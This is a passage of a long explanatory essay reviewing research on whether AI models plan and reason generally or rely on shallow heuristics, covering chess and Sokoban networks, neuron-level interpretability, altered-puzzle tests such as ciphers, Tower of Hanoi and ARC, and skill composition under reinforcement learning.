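A chess network shows signs of looking ahead, which goes beyond applying rules about the current position. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Erik Jenner and colleagues (2024) studied the network inside Leela Chess Zero, one of the strongest chess programs. The full program searches through possible moves, but they tested the network alone, which picks a move in a single forward pass. They used puzzles that had one best line of play and that a weaker network failed to solve.

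The network handles each square of the board as a separate token, so the researchers could disturb its activity one square at a time. In many puzzles, disturbing the square where the player's second move should land impaired the network's choice of first move far more than disturbing most other squares. Some attention heads carried information from the squares of later moves back to those of earlier ones. A probe could predict the best move two turns ahead with 92 per cent accuracy.

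This is good evidence that the network represents future moves and uses them to choose the present one. It is weaker evidence of search, in which a program compares many alternatives. A network that had memorised common combinations several moves long might show some of the same signs.

The evidence for planning is more complete in Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. The player can't pull a box, so one wrong push can make the puzzle unsolvable. In 2019, Arthur Guez and colleagues at DeepMind trained a network to play by reinforcement learning, without building in any planning. The network is recurrent, so it feeds its results back into the same layers. It solved more puzzles when the researchers let it run for a few extra steps before its first move.

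Thomas Bush and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, found that such a network's activity contained a plan of where it would move and which way it would push the boxes. The network used the extra time to improve the plan over successive steps, and when the researchers edited the plan, the network's behaviour changed accordingly. The process resembled a search that works forward from the boxes and backward from the targets at the same time.

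Mohammad Taufeeque and colleagues then traced much of the mechanism in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025). Small sets of weights, applied everywhere on the board and at every step, extend a planned path by a square or so. The strength of the activity along a path determines which of several competing paths survives. A rule that extends a path by one square is very shallow, but enough repetitions of it amount to planning. The network's individual parts don't look like search, much as Yudkowsky had suggested of the cat's brain.

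A network trained to play Sokoban is the best example so far of shallow heuristics that training has combined into planning. The combination works because the network can apply the same heuristics repeatedly, but it plans only in Sokoban.

### Neurons in larger models

Astral Codex Ten's 2026 overview, *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques*, reports that methods that had worked on very simple models failed on real language models in 2024 and 2025. Different teams divided the same model into features and got different results, and a feature that seemed to represent God also responded to text with no logical connection to religion.

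In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Nick Cammarata of Goodfire, a company that studies the insides of AI models, argued that researchers had given up on single neurons too early. One well-known neuron in an image network responded to both animal faces and the fronts of cars, and many researchers took this to mean that networks pack unrelated concepts together. According to the Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*, Cammarata thinks the neuron detects pointed shapes, since it also responds to pool tables but not to a dobermann's face. In 2023 he had interpreted only 1.7 per cent of the neurons in GPT-2 XL, an early language model. He now estimates that about 70 per cent of a random sample of 500 neurons have one main meaning.

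*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, Anthropic, November 2026) examined both what activates each neuron and what the neuron adds to the model's output. In about 1 per cent or fewer of the cases sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct adds the name John both when the model is asked about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and when it is asked who wrote the fourth Gospel. The researchers usually had to change many neurons to make the model get a fact wrong, but most of those neurons represented something related to the fact.

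Such findings support one part of the heuristics hypothesis, the claim that a network's computation consists of many simple learned functions feeding into one another. They do not show that the computation as a whole is shallow. A NAND gate is also easy to understand, but a computer made of NAND gates can run any program. Nanda, who now works at Google DeepMind, argued similarly in the Hindustan Times that a neuron for pointed objects might mean something quite different in combination with another neuron, so it will be hard to be sure that an explanation is complete.

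The number of neurons is also a problem, because someone could understand each one and still not see what they do together. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), the technical companion to Cammarata's essay, reported that only a small share of a model's neurons matter for any one token. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) repeated the measurement on 23 models. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed to keep predictions almost unchanged fell from 37.9 per cent in the smallest model to 21.5 per cent in the largest. But the largest model has so many more neurons that it needed about twenty times as many for each token as the smallest.

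Anthropic's 2026 paper *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* concerns a small set of representations that Claude can report on and reason with. According to a summary RSS Parrot relayed in July, these sit on top of a much larger amount of automatic processing. If so, asking whether a whole model is shallow may be too crude, because most of its processing could be automatic while a small part does something closer to deliberate reasoning.

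Two of the main teams in the field have stopped aiming for a full explanation of how models work. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (2025), Neel Nanda described his group's move at Google DeepMind from complete reverse-engineering to work that it could test on practical safety problems. Lindsey announced a similar change at Anthropic in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026), and wrote that a complete account of a model's mechanisms had proven difficult. He reported that translating a model's internal activity into text was going better, though not yet well enough to be a main line of defence.

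### The streetlight effect

Research on the insides of networks is biased toward structures that are easy to see. A neuron that responds to results between 150 and 180 is obvious from a single plot, but a complex structure spread over many layers may be visible only to someone who already suspects what it is. Researchers would therefore report mostly simple rules even if a network contained just as much complex structure.

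The methods add to this bias. Nikankin and colleagues acknowledge that they defined the types of heuristic themselves, from patterns that people can recognise. Like Kantamneni and Tegmark, they also traced only problems that the model got right. Anthropic's tracing method follows features from layer to layer but doesn't explain why attention draws on particular earlier tokens. When Lindsey and colleagues studied a circuit that finds the opposite of a word, a crucial step seemed to run through attention, which their method could not trace. This gap is serious if general reasoning depends on moving the right information to where it is needed.

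Most of the detailed results also concern a single forward pass, often in models that are years old. A current model may write thousands of tokens before it answers. Fully understanding how it produced one token would explain little about why the whole chain of thought works, just as knowing how a person adds 6 and 9 explains little about how they prove a theorem.

Clean algorithms, like simple rules, can be easy to find when the method of analysis suits them. Nanda and colleagues chose a problem that repeats every 113 numbers and analysed the network with Fourier transforms, which pick out repeating patterns. The networks that multiply had an equally clean method, but it looked disordered until somebody tried the right transform. Nobody knows which transform would work for a model that is proving a theorem, so failing to find an algorithm there is only weak evidence that the model doesn't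 have one.

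## Do altered problems expose shallow reasoning?

Researchers can also test a model's method without looking inside the network. They take a kind of problem the model can solve and either change something that should make no difference or make the problem longer. Column addition, for example, works the same way whether someone is counting apples or planets. If a model's accuracy falls when the problem mentions planets instead of apples, its answers depend on something that column addition ignores.

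A drop in performance on altered problems is weaker evidence of shallow reasoning than it looks, partly because it is hard to change only what shouldn't matter. In 2024, *LLM Generality is a Timeline Crux* cited block-stacking puzzles as some of the best evidence against general reasoning in language models. Larger models did better on the ordinary puzzles, but even the largest failed almost every time when researchers disguised the wording. In one disguise, objects could "feast" other objects, and another used random strings of letters and digits that a person could hardly have followed either. An update to the essay reported that OpenAI's o1-preview did much better on both the ordinary and the disguised puzzles, and counted this as significant evidence for general reasoning.

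People also reason less well about abstract or unfamiliar subjects, and *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures*, a survey by Song, Han and Goodman (2026), reports that models share this weakness. Even a correct procedure will fail more often on a longer problem, as with long sums. The most informative studies therefore vary several features of a problem separately and examine the mistakes as well as the score.

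### Shifting the alphabet

In *Deciphering the Factors Influencing the Efficacy of Chain-of-Thought*, Prabhakar, Griffiths and McCoy (2024) used shift ciphers, which replace each letter with the one a fixed number of places later in the alphabet. A shift of 3 turns CAT into FDW. They asked GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama 3.1 to decode seven-letter strings at all 25 possible shifts. The strings ranged from common words, such as "mariner", to nonsense, such as "xcbrouw".

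A model with a perfect procedure would decode every string. Other methods should each leave a recognisable pattern:

- A model that favours likely text will do better on words than on nonsense.
- A model that has memorised examples will do better at the shifts that are common online. The commonest by far is 13, which people on internet forums use to hide spoilers.
- A model that counts through the alphabet but sometimes slips will do worse at larger shifts. If it counts each place correctly 99 per cent of the time, it will decode 93 per cent of seven-letter strings at a shift of 1, but only 43 per cent at a shift of 12.

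GPT-4 showed all three patterns. It averaged 32 per cent accuracy when it wrote out its answer letter by letter. Accuracy fell as the shift rose from 1 to 12 and recovered towards 25, presumably because going back 25 places is the same as going forward one. But accuracy jumped at 13, although that shift takes the most counting. At 13, GPT-4 decoded 70 of 100 common words but only 26 of 100 nonsense strings.

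Some of GPT-4's mistakes suggest a real procedure. To undo a shift of 20, you can go back 20 places or forward 6, and GPT-4 sometimes went back 6. Someone counting could easily make this mistake, but a memorised list of words wouldn't explain it. Other mistakes show GPT-4 overriding the procedure. For 55 of the 100 common words at a shift of 13, it got at least one letter wrong and then wrote the correct word anyway. It decoded 16 of the nonsense strings correctly letter by letter, but then gave a wrong final answer for 9 of them.

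When the researchers replaced the letters with numbers, GPT-4 did almost perfectly, so it could do the arithmetic. They concluded that it combined memory and a preference for likely text with a noisy form of genuine reasoning. GPT-4 dates from 2023 and its scores are out of date, but the experiment showed that one model can use both a procedure and shallow cues on the same problem. A drop in accuracy can therefore show that a model relies on shallow cues without showing that it lacks the procedure.

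### Longer puzzles

Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple ran the best-known test of length in *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025). They gave four puzzles to models that write a long chain of thought before answering, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini. One puzzle was the Tower of Hanoi, in which a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. Each extra disk roughly doubles the number of moves needed, from 31 for five disks to 255 for eight and 1,023 for ten.

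The models did well on small puzzles, but each puzzle had a size beyond which they almost never succeeded. For the Tower of Hanoi, accuracy began to collapse at seven or eight disks. Near that point the models also began to write less, though they mostly had plenty of their 64,000 tokens left. Putting the solution algorithm in the prompt, so that the models only had to follow it, made almost no difference. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that the models had failed to develop reasoning that generalises beyond a certain complexity.

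Lawsen (2025) argued in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* that the tests were to blame for the models' failures. A solution for thirteen disks takes about 82,000 tokens at about ten tokens a move, which is more than the limit, and one model wrote that it was stopping to avoid making the answer too long. Another puzzle, in which actors and their agents cross a river, has no solution with six or more pairs and a boat that holds three, yet Shojaee and colleagues counted every attempt at these versions as a failure. Lawsen also asked several models for a short program that would print the moves for fifteen disks. Their accuracy was very high, but Lawsen could afford only a few trials.

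Shojaee and colleagues then dropped the river puzzles with six or more pairs and the towers of more than twelve disks. Their main result still holds, because the models failed on much smaller puzzles. A solution for eight disks takes only about 2,550 tokens, and the first wrong move typically came around move 40. The models also mostly failed the three-pair river puzzle, which takes only 11 moves. Lawsen's programs are ambiguous evidence, since the training data probably contained similar ones.

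It is less clear whether the models lacked a method or had one and made mistakes carrying it out. A constant error rate per move doesn't fit the results. A model that made its first mistake after 40 moves on average would complete the 31 moves for five disks less than half the time, yet Claude 3.7 Sonnet almost always completed them. Its error rate per move must have risen with the number of disks.

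Shojaee and colleagues also made DeepSeek-R1 always choose its most probable token. It collapsed at eight disks instead of nine, and they concluded that random choices between tokens were not the main cause. But errors can also arise in the calculations before the model chooses a token, as Prabhakar and colleagues had pointed out about GPT-4.

Two papers give models the algorithm and examine how they carry it out. *A model of errors in transformers* (2026) used a ten-disk Tower of Hanoi with randomly ordered labels, so that a memorised solution would not help. The prompt told models to find the disk for each move by writing the move's number in binary and locating the last 1. Move 6, for example, is 110, whose last 1 is second from the right, so the second-smallest disk moves. Accuracy still collapsed as the number of moves grew. On a different task, where the prompt also contained the algorithm,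 every model's accuracy followed the declining curve predicted by the paper's theory of errors. This suggests that ordinary errors can produce an apparent collapse. *LEAD* (2026) makes models write down the position after each move, which distinguishes choosing a wrong move from misrecording the result of a right one.

Newer models may not have the problem. In 2026 Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI told Quanta Magazine that Apple's results came from a training quirk in models that are now obsolete. He said that models from GPT-5.5 onwards don't have this quirk, and that it would be interesting to revisit the results. Subbarao Kambhampati instead thinks Apple found the limit of the models' training in following steps, and that newer models have pushed this limit back unevenly, mostly without learning the algorithms. If he is right, current models should still collapse on longer puzzles, even when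 they have room to write out the full solution.

### Coloured grids

Unlike the Tower of Hanoi, which mostly tests whether a model can follow a method, François Chollet's ARC puzzles test whether it can work one out for itself. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, before and after some change, and the solver has to infer the rule and apply it to a new grid. Models now score close to perfect on ARC, but in 2024 their poor results were often cited as evidence that they could not reason. As of 10 November 2026, AnotherWrapper's leaderboard *ARC-AGI* (2026) lists OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 98.5 per cent on the original puzzles and 95 per cent on the harder ARC-AGI-2.

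In *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025) gave models 480 simple puzzles in the style of ARC, each built around a concept such as "inside and outside". They also asked the models to state the rule for each puzzle, because a correct grid does not show which rule a model used. OpenAI's o3 solved 76 per cent of the puzzles and people solved 73 per cent. But about 27 per cent of o3's correct answers came with a rule that was wrong or that worked in an unintended way, compared with about 7 per cent of people's.

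In one puzzle, for example, the right answer is the colour in the middle of the input. The models received the colours as numbers, and Claude Sonnet 4's rule was to take the numbers that appeared least often, sort them, and return the second smallest. This gave the right colour only because of how the colours happened to be numbered.

The comparison with people is imperfect because they saw pictures and might have used similar shortcuts if they had seen numbers. The researchers also could not classify about a fifth of the rules people gave with correct answers. A second experiment avoids these problems. The researchers replaced the ten digits with symbols such as "?" and "&", and GPT-5.2's accuracy on the original ARC puzzles fell from 77 to 63 per cent in one run and from 81 to 67 per cent in another. The digits are arbitrary labels, so replacing them shouldn't matter. GPT-5.2 evidently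 relied on them to some extent, but it still solved most of the puzzles without them.

Accuracy can also make a model look worse than it is. When o3 received the puzzles as images, it stated the intended rule for 40 per cent of them but produced the correct grid for 29 per cent.

In *ConceptARC at Scale*, Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026) tested whether models apply a rule consistently. They generated 1,600 new puzzles with ten test grids each and gave them to open-weight models, which are usually weaker than the leading commercial ones. The best of these, Qwen3.5-27B, solved at least one grid in 93 per cent of the puzzles but all ten in only 23 per cent. Slips can explain some of this gap, because a model that knew every rule but got one grid in ten wrong would solve all ten grids in only 35 per cent of the puzzles. But Qwen got more than a third of all the grids wrong, which suggests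 that many of its rules covered only some of the cases.

More examples might help. The same researchers trained a tiny network on these puzzles alone. With three examples of each puzzle, it solved all ten test grids for 2 per cent of the puzzles. With 24 examples, it did so for 58 per cent, more than any of the language models, which had seen three examples of each.

They also found that Qwen's internal activity tended to be similar for puzzles that needed the same operation, such as recolouring or moving objects, even when the grids looked different. They have not yet tested whether the model uses this similarity to find its answers. *PotARCin* (Beger, Yi and Mitchell, 2026) presents a broader test of understanding that checks five uses of each rule, only one of which is producing the output grid.

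### Unfamiliar games

ARC Prize, the foundation behind the ARC tests, released ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026. Its 135 small interactive games test how a player handles novelty and ambiguity, plans, and adapts, according to the foundation's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*. The first results looked like strong evidence against general reasoning. GPT-5.5 scored 0.43 per cent and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 0.18 per cent, against a human baseline of 100 per cent, the blogger ddxgz reported in *ARC-AGI-3 shows there is still a huge gap*.

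This gap narrowed within months. According to The Decoder, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8 per cent, Claude Opus 5 then scored 30.2 per cent, and GPT-6 Astra has since scored higher. ARC Prize attributed Opus 5's lead to stronger logical reasoning. Opus 5 translated tasks into algebra and worked out equations for reflections, which the testers had not seen a model do before.

Extra software around a model also helps. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* lists a system called Tycho at 100 per cent on the public demonstration games in July 2026. Tycho can build a program that simulates a game's rules, test it for errors, and use it to plan. Tycho's score is weaker evidence than a score on secret games, because developers can study the public ones in advance.

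In 2025, *Surprising LLM reasoning failures make me think we still need qualitative breakthroughs* collected simple tasks that the models of the time failed, and argued that the models could not generalise far beyond their training. The essay added that later success on the same tasks would prove nothing, because developers could train models on them. That is a fair point about any published task, but if the models can't generalise far, new models should keep failing new tasks of similar difficulty. ARC-AGI-3 was such a task, and models did poorly on it for only a few months. Developers may have trained their models on similar games, but the models still had to apply what they had learned to games they hadn't seen.

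### Orbits without gravity

A model can also predict almost perfectly without having learned what produces the data. Vafa and colleagues showed this in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025) by training a transformer on planetary orbits and testing whether it had learned Newton's mechanics. Kepler had described the orbits as ellipses, and Newton later explained them by a force that weakens with the square of the distance. Either account is enough to predict where a planet will go next, but Newton's also explains falling apples and the tides.

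The researchers tested what the network had learned by giving it a small amount of information about a new task and observing how it extrapolated. A network that had learned Newton's mechanics should extrapolate in line with the forces between the bodies, but this one did not. *From Kepler to Newton* (2026) notes that gravitational force did not emerge inside the network even after training on 20 billion tokens.

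The same test gave a similar result for Othello, where trained networks tended to generalise based on which moves were legal. Probes can recover the whole board from such a network, so a network can contain a model of the world and still generalise from something shallower.

The orbit network is probably the clearest example of what Yudkowsky calls a shallow pattern, since it predicted orbits accurately without capturing their cause. It is weaker evidence about what language models can learn, because it was trained only to predict orbits and learning the force would have improved its training score little. Kepler did not find Newton's law either, and his reasoning was not shallow.

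### Uneven failure

Some kinds of failure have persisted through several generations of models. In their survey, Song and colleagues report that earlier information interferes with later updates far more in models than in people. Models also change their answers when someone reorders the information, rewords a question without changing its meaning, or adds irrelevant details. Fixes that work in one context often fail in another. Many of the surveyed studies tested models from 2023 to 2025, so the survey is a better guide to the kinds of failure than to how often today's models fail.

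Failures that depend on how familiar a problem is reveal the most about how a model solves it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet could solve a Tower of Hanoi that takes 31 moves but not a river-crossing puzzle that takes 11, though the river puzzle has far fewer possibilities to search. Shojaee and colleagues suspect that the river puzzle is rarer on the web. If the model had relied on one general search method, the river puzzle should have been easier. GPT-4's success with a shift of 13 is similar evidence, because a cipher's popularity doesn't make it easier to count through the alphabet. In both cases, the model's performance depended on something besides a general algorithm for the task.

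A model that fails a puzzle may still know an algorithm for solving it. *Surprising LLM reasoning failures make me think we still need qualitative breakthroughs* describes a sliding-tile puzzle that takes 15 moves to solve. Claude 3.7 Sonnet made illegal moves, and GPT-4.5 claimed that the minimum was 30 moves. But when Claude was first asked how to solve such puzzles in general, it described a suitable algorithm. Given the same puzzle next, it wrote and ran a program that found the 15-move solution.

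Claude could therefore produce a general algorithm for the puzzle but did not apply it without a hint. Anthropic's researchers studied addition in Claude 3.5 Haiku and could not explain how the model recognises which method a problem calls for. A model that contained many exact algorithms but chose between them unreliably could fail as unevenly as one that contained only heuristics.

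## Does training combine old skills into new ones?

A model that only chose among stored methods could solve only problems that fit one of them. To solve other problems, it would have to combine methods in ways that weren't in its training data. This is hard to test because developers rarely publish that data, so outsiders can't check it for a particular combination.

### Counting the combinations

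*Skill-Mix* (Yu, Kaur and colleagues, 2023) got round this by counting the possible combinations of skills and topics. It lists 101 language skills, such as metaphor and modus ponens (inferring Q from "if P then Q" and P), and 100 fairly rare topics, such as sewing and duelling. In the test, a model must write a short text about a randomly chosen topic, using a few randomly chosen skills. There are about 79 million ways to choose five of the 101 skills, and about 7.9 billion combinations when the topic is included.

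One request was for a few sentences about duelling that used four skills. GPT-4 wrote as a duellist who says victory is as certain as an object's fall to the ground. The duellist claims to be nimble, like most others with such a reputation, and says only an uneven battlefield could cause a defeat. The researchers took more than seven minutes on average to answer such a request themselves.

A training corpus has billions of sentences, so it could already contain many of the billions of possible skill combinations. To check this, Yu and colleagues removed the 17 most common skills and estimated how often the rest appear in RedPajama, an open training corpus of up to 50 billion sentences. On average, a given skill appeared at most 1.44 per cent of the time and a given topic 0.22 per cent. If skills occur independently, the expected number of passages with five particular skills and one particular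 topic is 0.0144⁵ × 0.0022 × 50 billion, or about 0.07, so at most about 7 per cent of the combinations appear in the corpus. GPT-4 earned full marks on 12 per cent of combinations, so at least five in every twelve of its successes must have been new. With six skills, about 0.1 per cent of combinations appear in the corpus and GPT-4 succeeded on 8 per cent, so almost all its successes were new.

The argument is sound, but it rests on little data. Removing the common skills would leave about 39 of the original hundred five-skill combinations, so 12 per cent is about five successes, and GPT-4 had three attempts at each combination. GPT-4's training data are also secret. If they were ten times the size of RedPajama, the result for five skills would no longer support the argument, though the result for six would.

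*Skill-Mix* also tests an easy kind of combination. A metaphor in one sentence rarely depends on the syllogism in the next, whereas each step of a proof uses the results of earlier steps. Models seem to need little help with the easy kind. In *Skill Neologisms* (2026), a small Llama model was taught two logical skills separately and could then use both in one text. But the training texts for each skill had already mixed it with others, so the model had been trained on combinations.

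### Hundreds of attempts at one problem

Reinforcement learning seems the most likely stage of training to produce new combinations, because the model learns from its own attempts. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared models trained with reinforcement learning to their base models. They allowed up to hundreds of attempts at each problem and counted it as solved if any attempt was right.

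The trained models did better with one attempt at each problem, but the base models overtook them when given tens or hundreds. This happened in mathematics, programming and problems with pictures. On one set of mathematics problems, a base model with 32 billion parameters was about 9 percentage points ahead after 128 attempts.

Suppose a base model solves each of two problems once in a hundred attempts. It has a 92 per cent chance of solving each within 256 attempts. Suppose training then raises its success rate on one problem to 90 per cent and lowers it to zero on the other. Its average score on a single attempt rises from 1 to 45 per cent, but it can solve only one of the two problems. Yue and colleagues saw a similar trade-off during training. Success on the first attempt at the training problems rose from 26.1 to 42.5 per cent, while success within 256 attempts fell.

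Yue and colleagues read a base model's solutions to the hardest school mathematics problems it had solved. For 24 of the 25 problems, at least one attempt used correct reasoning, so lucky guesses don't explain the base models' success. The base model also gave a high probability to the solutions of the model trained with reinforcement learning. The researchers concluded that reinforcement learning selects among kinds of reasoning the base model already has. By contrast, training on a stronger model's solutions raised the score at any number of attempts.

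However, selection can amount to a new ability when a problem has many steps. If training raises the reliability of each of 100 steps from 90 to 99.9 per cent, the chance of a full solution rises from about one in 38,000 to nine in ten. The original chance is far too low for a solution to be likely to appear in 256 attempts. To test whether training has this effect, researchers need problems that the base model almost never solves.

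### One function inside another

Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, built such problems from 25 functions that alter strings of letters. The functions had meaningless names, such as func_16, so a model could not guess what they did. One removes repeated neighbouring letters and another reverses the string. Together they change "tiheass" to "tiheas" and then to "saehit". The researchers first taught Llama-3.1-8B each function on its own, then trained it with reinforcement learning that rewarded only correct final answers. They tested the model on combinations of functions that had not been used in this second stage.

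After practising single functions, the model got about 90 per cent of them right, but below 25 per cent of nested pairs and almost nothing longer. Practising pairs raised its accuracy from 5 to about 30 per cent on three nested functions and from 1 to 15 per cent on four, though it had practised neither. Reinforcement learning also mattered. When the model instead learned to imitate its own correct solutions to the same pairs, it got only 15 per cent of new pairs right and almost no triples.

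The trained model's lead over its starting point grew with extra attempts, the opposite of what Yue and colleagues had found. On five nested functions, the lead rose from 4 percentage points with one attempt to about 25 with 1,024. Before training on pairs, the model's most common mistake on three-function problems was to ignore the nesting, for example by analysing only one function. Afterwards it never did this, and mostly failed by getting a single function wrong.

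The skill carried over to Countdown, a game where players combine given numbers to reach a target. Training on nested strings raised accuracy on three-number problems from about 17 to 35 per cent, provided the model had already learned the game's basic arithmetic.

This is good evidence of a new ability, but the model had not learned a general algorithm that it applied with occasional errors. It got 64 per cent of pairs right, which would mean 80 per cent accuracy per function if errors were independent. At that rate it should have got 51 per cent of triples and 41 per cent of quadruples right, but it got far fewer. Some functions lengthen the string and make the next one harder, which may explain part of the shortfall.

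It is also unclear how new the idea of nesting was to the model. Llama's training data presumably included a lot of computer code, where nested functions are common. *Select and Improve* (Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman, 2026) used a less familiar task, arithmetic on an 11-hour clock with arbitrary symbols for the numbers. Some problems had several parts, each using the answer to the one before. If the model had been given worked examples with two parts, reinforcement learning extended its ability to problems with three to five. Without those examples it made no progress, although it could do the individual parts.

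Krishnamurthy and colleagues note that this conflicts with Yuan's result. A likely explanation is that reinforcement learning needs occasional successes to build on. Yuan's model practised combining two parts, which it sometimes got right, while the other model went straight to three or more. *Compositional Self-Improvement* (2026) reports results that fit this explanation. On strings with four nested functions, accuracy stayed below 3 per cent with reinforcement learning alone. A model that first studied worked examples of combinations reached about 40 per cent, and reinforcement learning then raised that to about 50.

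### Choosing a method

*Select and Improve* also shows how much models can gain from selection. In some of the clock problems, the model had to find the result from a starting number, and in others it had to find the starting number from the result. It could work forwards or backwards on either kind, but each method suited one of them. Models that had learned only one method levelled off at 50 to 60 per cent. A model that had learned both began by choosing between them at random and reached at least 95 per cent, mainly by learning when to use each.

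Large models may also gain a lot from better choosing when to use the skills they already have. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) cites evidence that base models can already backtrack and check their work, and that reinforcement learning mainly teaches them when to do so. In one of the studies it cites, starting a Qwen3 base model's answer with a short cue such as "Alright" recovered much of the gain from reinforcement learning. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a similar problem with the sliding-tile puzzle. It had learned a suitable algorithm but used it only after a hint.

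### Known methods and new ones

Sun, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *OMEGA*, separated combining methods from inventing them. They trained Qwen2.5-7B by reinforcement learning on a thousand mathematics problems at a time, then tested it in three ways:

- On harder problems of the same type, it often improved a great deal. Accuracy on harder logic puzzles, for example, rose by 53 percentage points.
- On problems that needed two skills it had practised separately, it usually gained 6 points or less, even where it had become good at both.
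- On problems that needed a new method, accuracy mostly stayed near zero.

In one test of the last kind, the model practised solving equations by testing fractions as possible solutions. It then had to solve x⁵ + 10x³ + 20x − 4 = 0, which has no whole-number or fractional solution. Substituting x = t − 2/t turns the equation into t⁵ − 32/t⁵ = 4, which is a quadratic in t⁵, and t⁵ = 8 solves it. The algebra is ordinary once someone has thought of the substitution. Yudkowsky thought that inventing a new way to represent a question was also one of the steps nanotechnology would require.

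Training sometimes made the model less flexible. Its score on unusual problems about the rank of a matrix fell from 70 to 40 per cent after training on the standard ones.

Yuan and colleagues argue that the poor results on combined skills arose because the training never rewarded combining them. Later experiments support this explanation. He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, had models insert items into data structures, such as lists, and delete them. Practising mixed sequences of operations improved performance on both sequences and single operations, while practising single operations helped little or not at all with sequences. *Composition-RL* (2026) joined pairs of ordinary mathematics problems so that solving the second required the answer to the first. Practising these pairs raised a small model's accuracy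 on chains of three problems from 40 to 69 per cent.

How models learn to combine skills still depends on the shape of the problem. Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, found that models trained on Countdown could build expressions of shapes they had not practised. But the models did persistently worse on expressions nested towards the right, even when the number of nested steps was the same. A general procedure for combining results would presumably work equally well in either direction.

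There is less evidence that reinforcement learning produces new methods. Krishnamurthy and colleagues saw none emerge. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) describes a trained model that beat its base model even when both had 256 attempts, but a teacher guided the model on the problems that were hardest for it, so the new methods may have come from the teacher. These studies mostly used small models and short training, so they are a poor guide to what new methods the largest models can produce.

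### What the written steps contribute

A model could also combine skills by writing down one result and using it in the next step. If chains of thought work this way, corrupting the written steps should make the answers less accurate. But Kambhampati's laboratory found that wrong or irrelevant steps did not hurt performance on its formal reasoning task. According to Quanta Magazine, a model trained only on correct steps sometimes wrote invalid ones and still reached the right solution.

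In 2024, researchers at New York University went further and found that rows of dots could work in place of a readable chain of thought. Dots can help because each one gives the network another position at which to calculate. But a dot carries no result from one forward pass to the next. As *Ceiling of a Task* (2026) points out, the dots' content is fixed in advance, so all the extra calculation happens within one pass. Dots therefore let a model do more calculations at once, but not more in a row. They might help it check many possibilities side by side, but should be little use for following a ball through a long series of cup shuffles.

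A 2025 study from Northeastern University and the University of California, Berkeley, found that 30 to 60 per cent of the steps leading open models wrote when answering mathematics questions had minimal effect on their answers. Removing half of them barely lowered performance.

Much of this text may be redundant. Sun and colleagues found that models often reached the right answer early and then spent thousands more tokens checking it. Removing these checks would rarely change a right answer. The extra text can also do harm. In about 38 per cent of the wrong answers to the easiest problems, the models had first found the right answer and then switched to a wrong one.

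If a model worked out its whole solution before writing, its internal activity at the start should reveal the later steps. *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?* (2026) found only limited foresight, except on tasks with a regular pattern, such as parity. This suggests that models usually work out their solutions as they write, although probes of internal activity can miss information that is there.

A model's written reasoning probably matters more on some tasks than on others, and training does little to reduce this difference. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) concludes that rewarding only right answers does not ensure that the written reasoning influences the model's answer or that a reader can check that reasoning.

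Models can also solve some problems without writing anything down. Redwood Research's *Measuring no CoT math time horizon* measures this ability by how long a person would need to solve the problems that a model gets right half the time when it answers immediately. Claude Opus 4.5 estimated the human times. The measure can't separate calculation from memory, because a model may remember the answer to a problem that would take a person several minutes.

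### Approximate retrieval

Kambhampati thinks the odd results with written steps occur because models retrieve more than they reason. Training has given them an enormous store of written solutions, and the text they produce before answering makes a suitable continuation more likely. He compares this to mumbling to jog one's memory, where the words don't have to make sense. He thinks models do best in mathematics and programming because answers there are easy to check, which gives training a clear signal.

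Bubeck says that OpenAI's model reasoned its way to the unit distance proof as a person would, without a proof checker, and that anyone can read its chain of thought. But OpenAI published only a summary, which two human experts had rewritten with the help of another OpenAI model, so outsiders can't remove or replace the original steps to test whether they mattered.

The retrieval hypothesis explains several results well. If the text only helps the model retrieve what it learned in training, irrelevant steps may work as well as correct ones, and the word "Alright" may be enough to bring back a useful style of solution. The hypothesis also explains why GPT-4 succeeded with the popular cipher shift of 13 and why models failed on equations that needed an unfamiliar substitution.

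Yuan's strings are harder to explain this way. The functions' names were arbitrary and the inputs random, so the model could not have retrieved the answers. It may have retrieved the idea of working from the innermost function outwards, and it had memorised what each function does, but it still had to apply the functions in sequence to a string it had never seen. The small transformers failed to follow shuffles unless they could read their intermediate results back. This is also a problem for the hypothesis, because the content of those results mattered.

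What a model can do by retrieval depends a lot on how large the retrieved pieces are. If it retrieves whole solutions and adapts them, it should fail on most of Yuan's problems even after practising pairs. If it retrieves one small step at a time and each step uses the previous result, it works much like Malach's linear predictor, and retrieval could amount to running a program. Kambhampati probably has larger pieces in mind, since he thinks models mostly don't learn the algorithms.

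Researchers could test this by comparing how well models handle common and rare combinations of equally familiar parts. If models retrieve large pieces, they should do much worse on the rare combinations. Invented functions like Yuan's would suit the test because researchers could control how often each combination appeared in training.

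## Can a mechanism be classed as a heuristic or a general algorithm?

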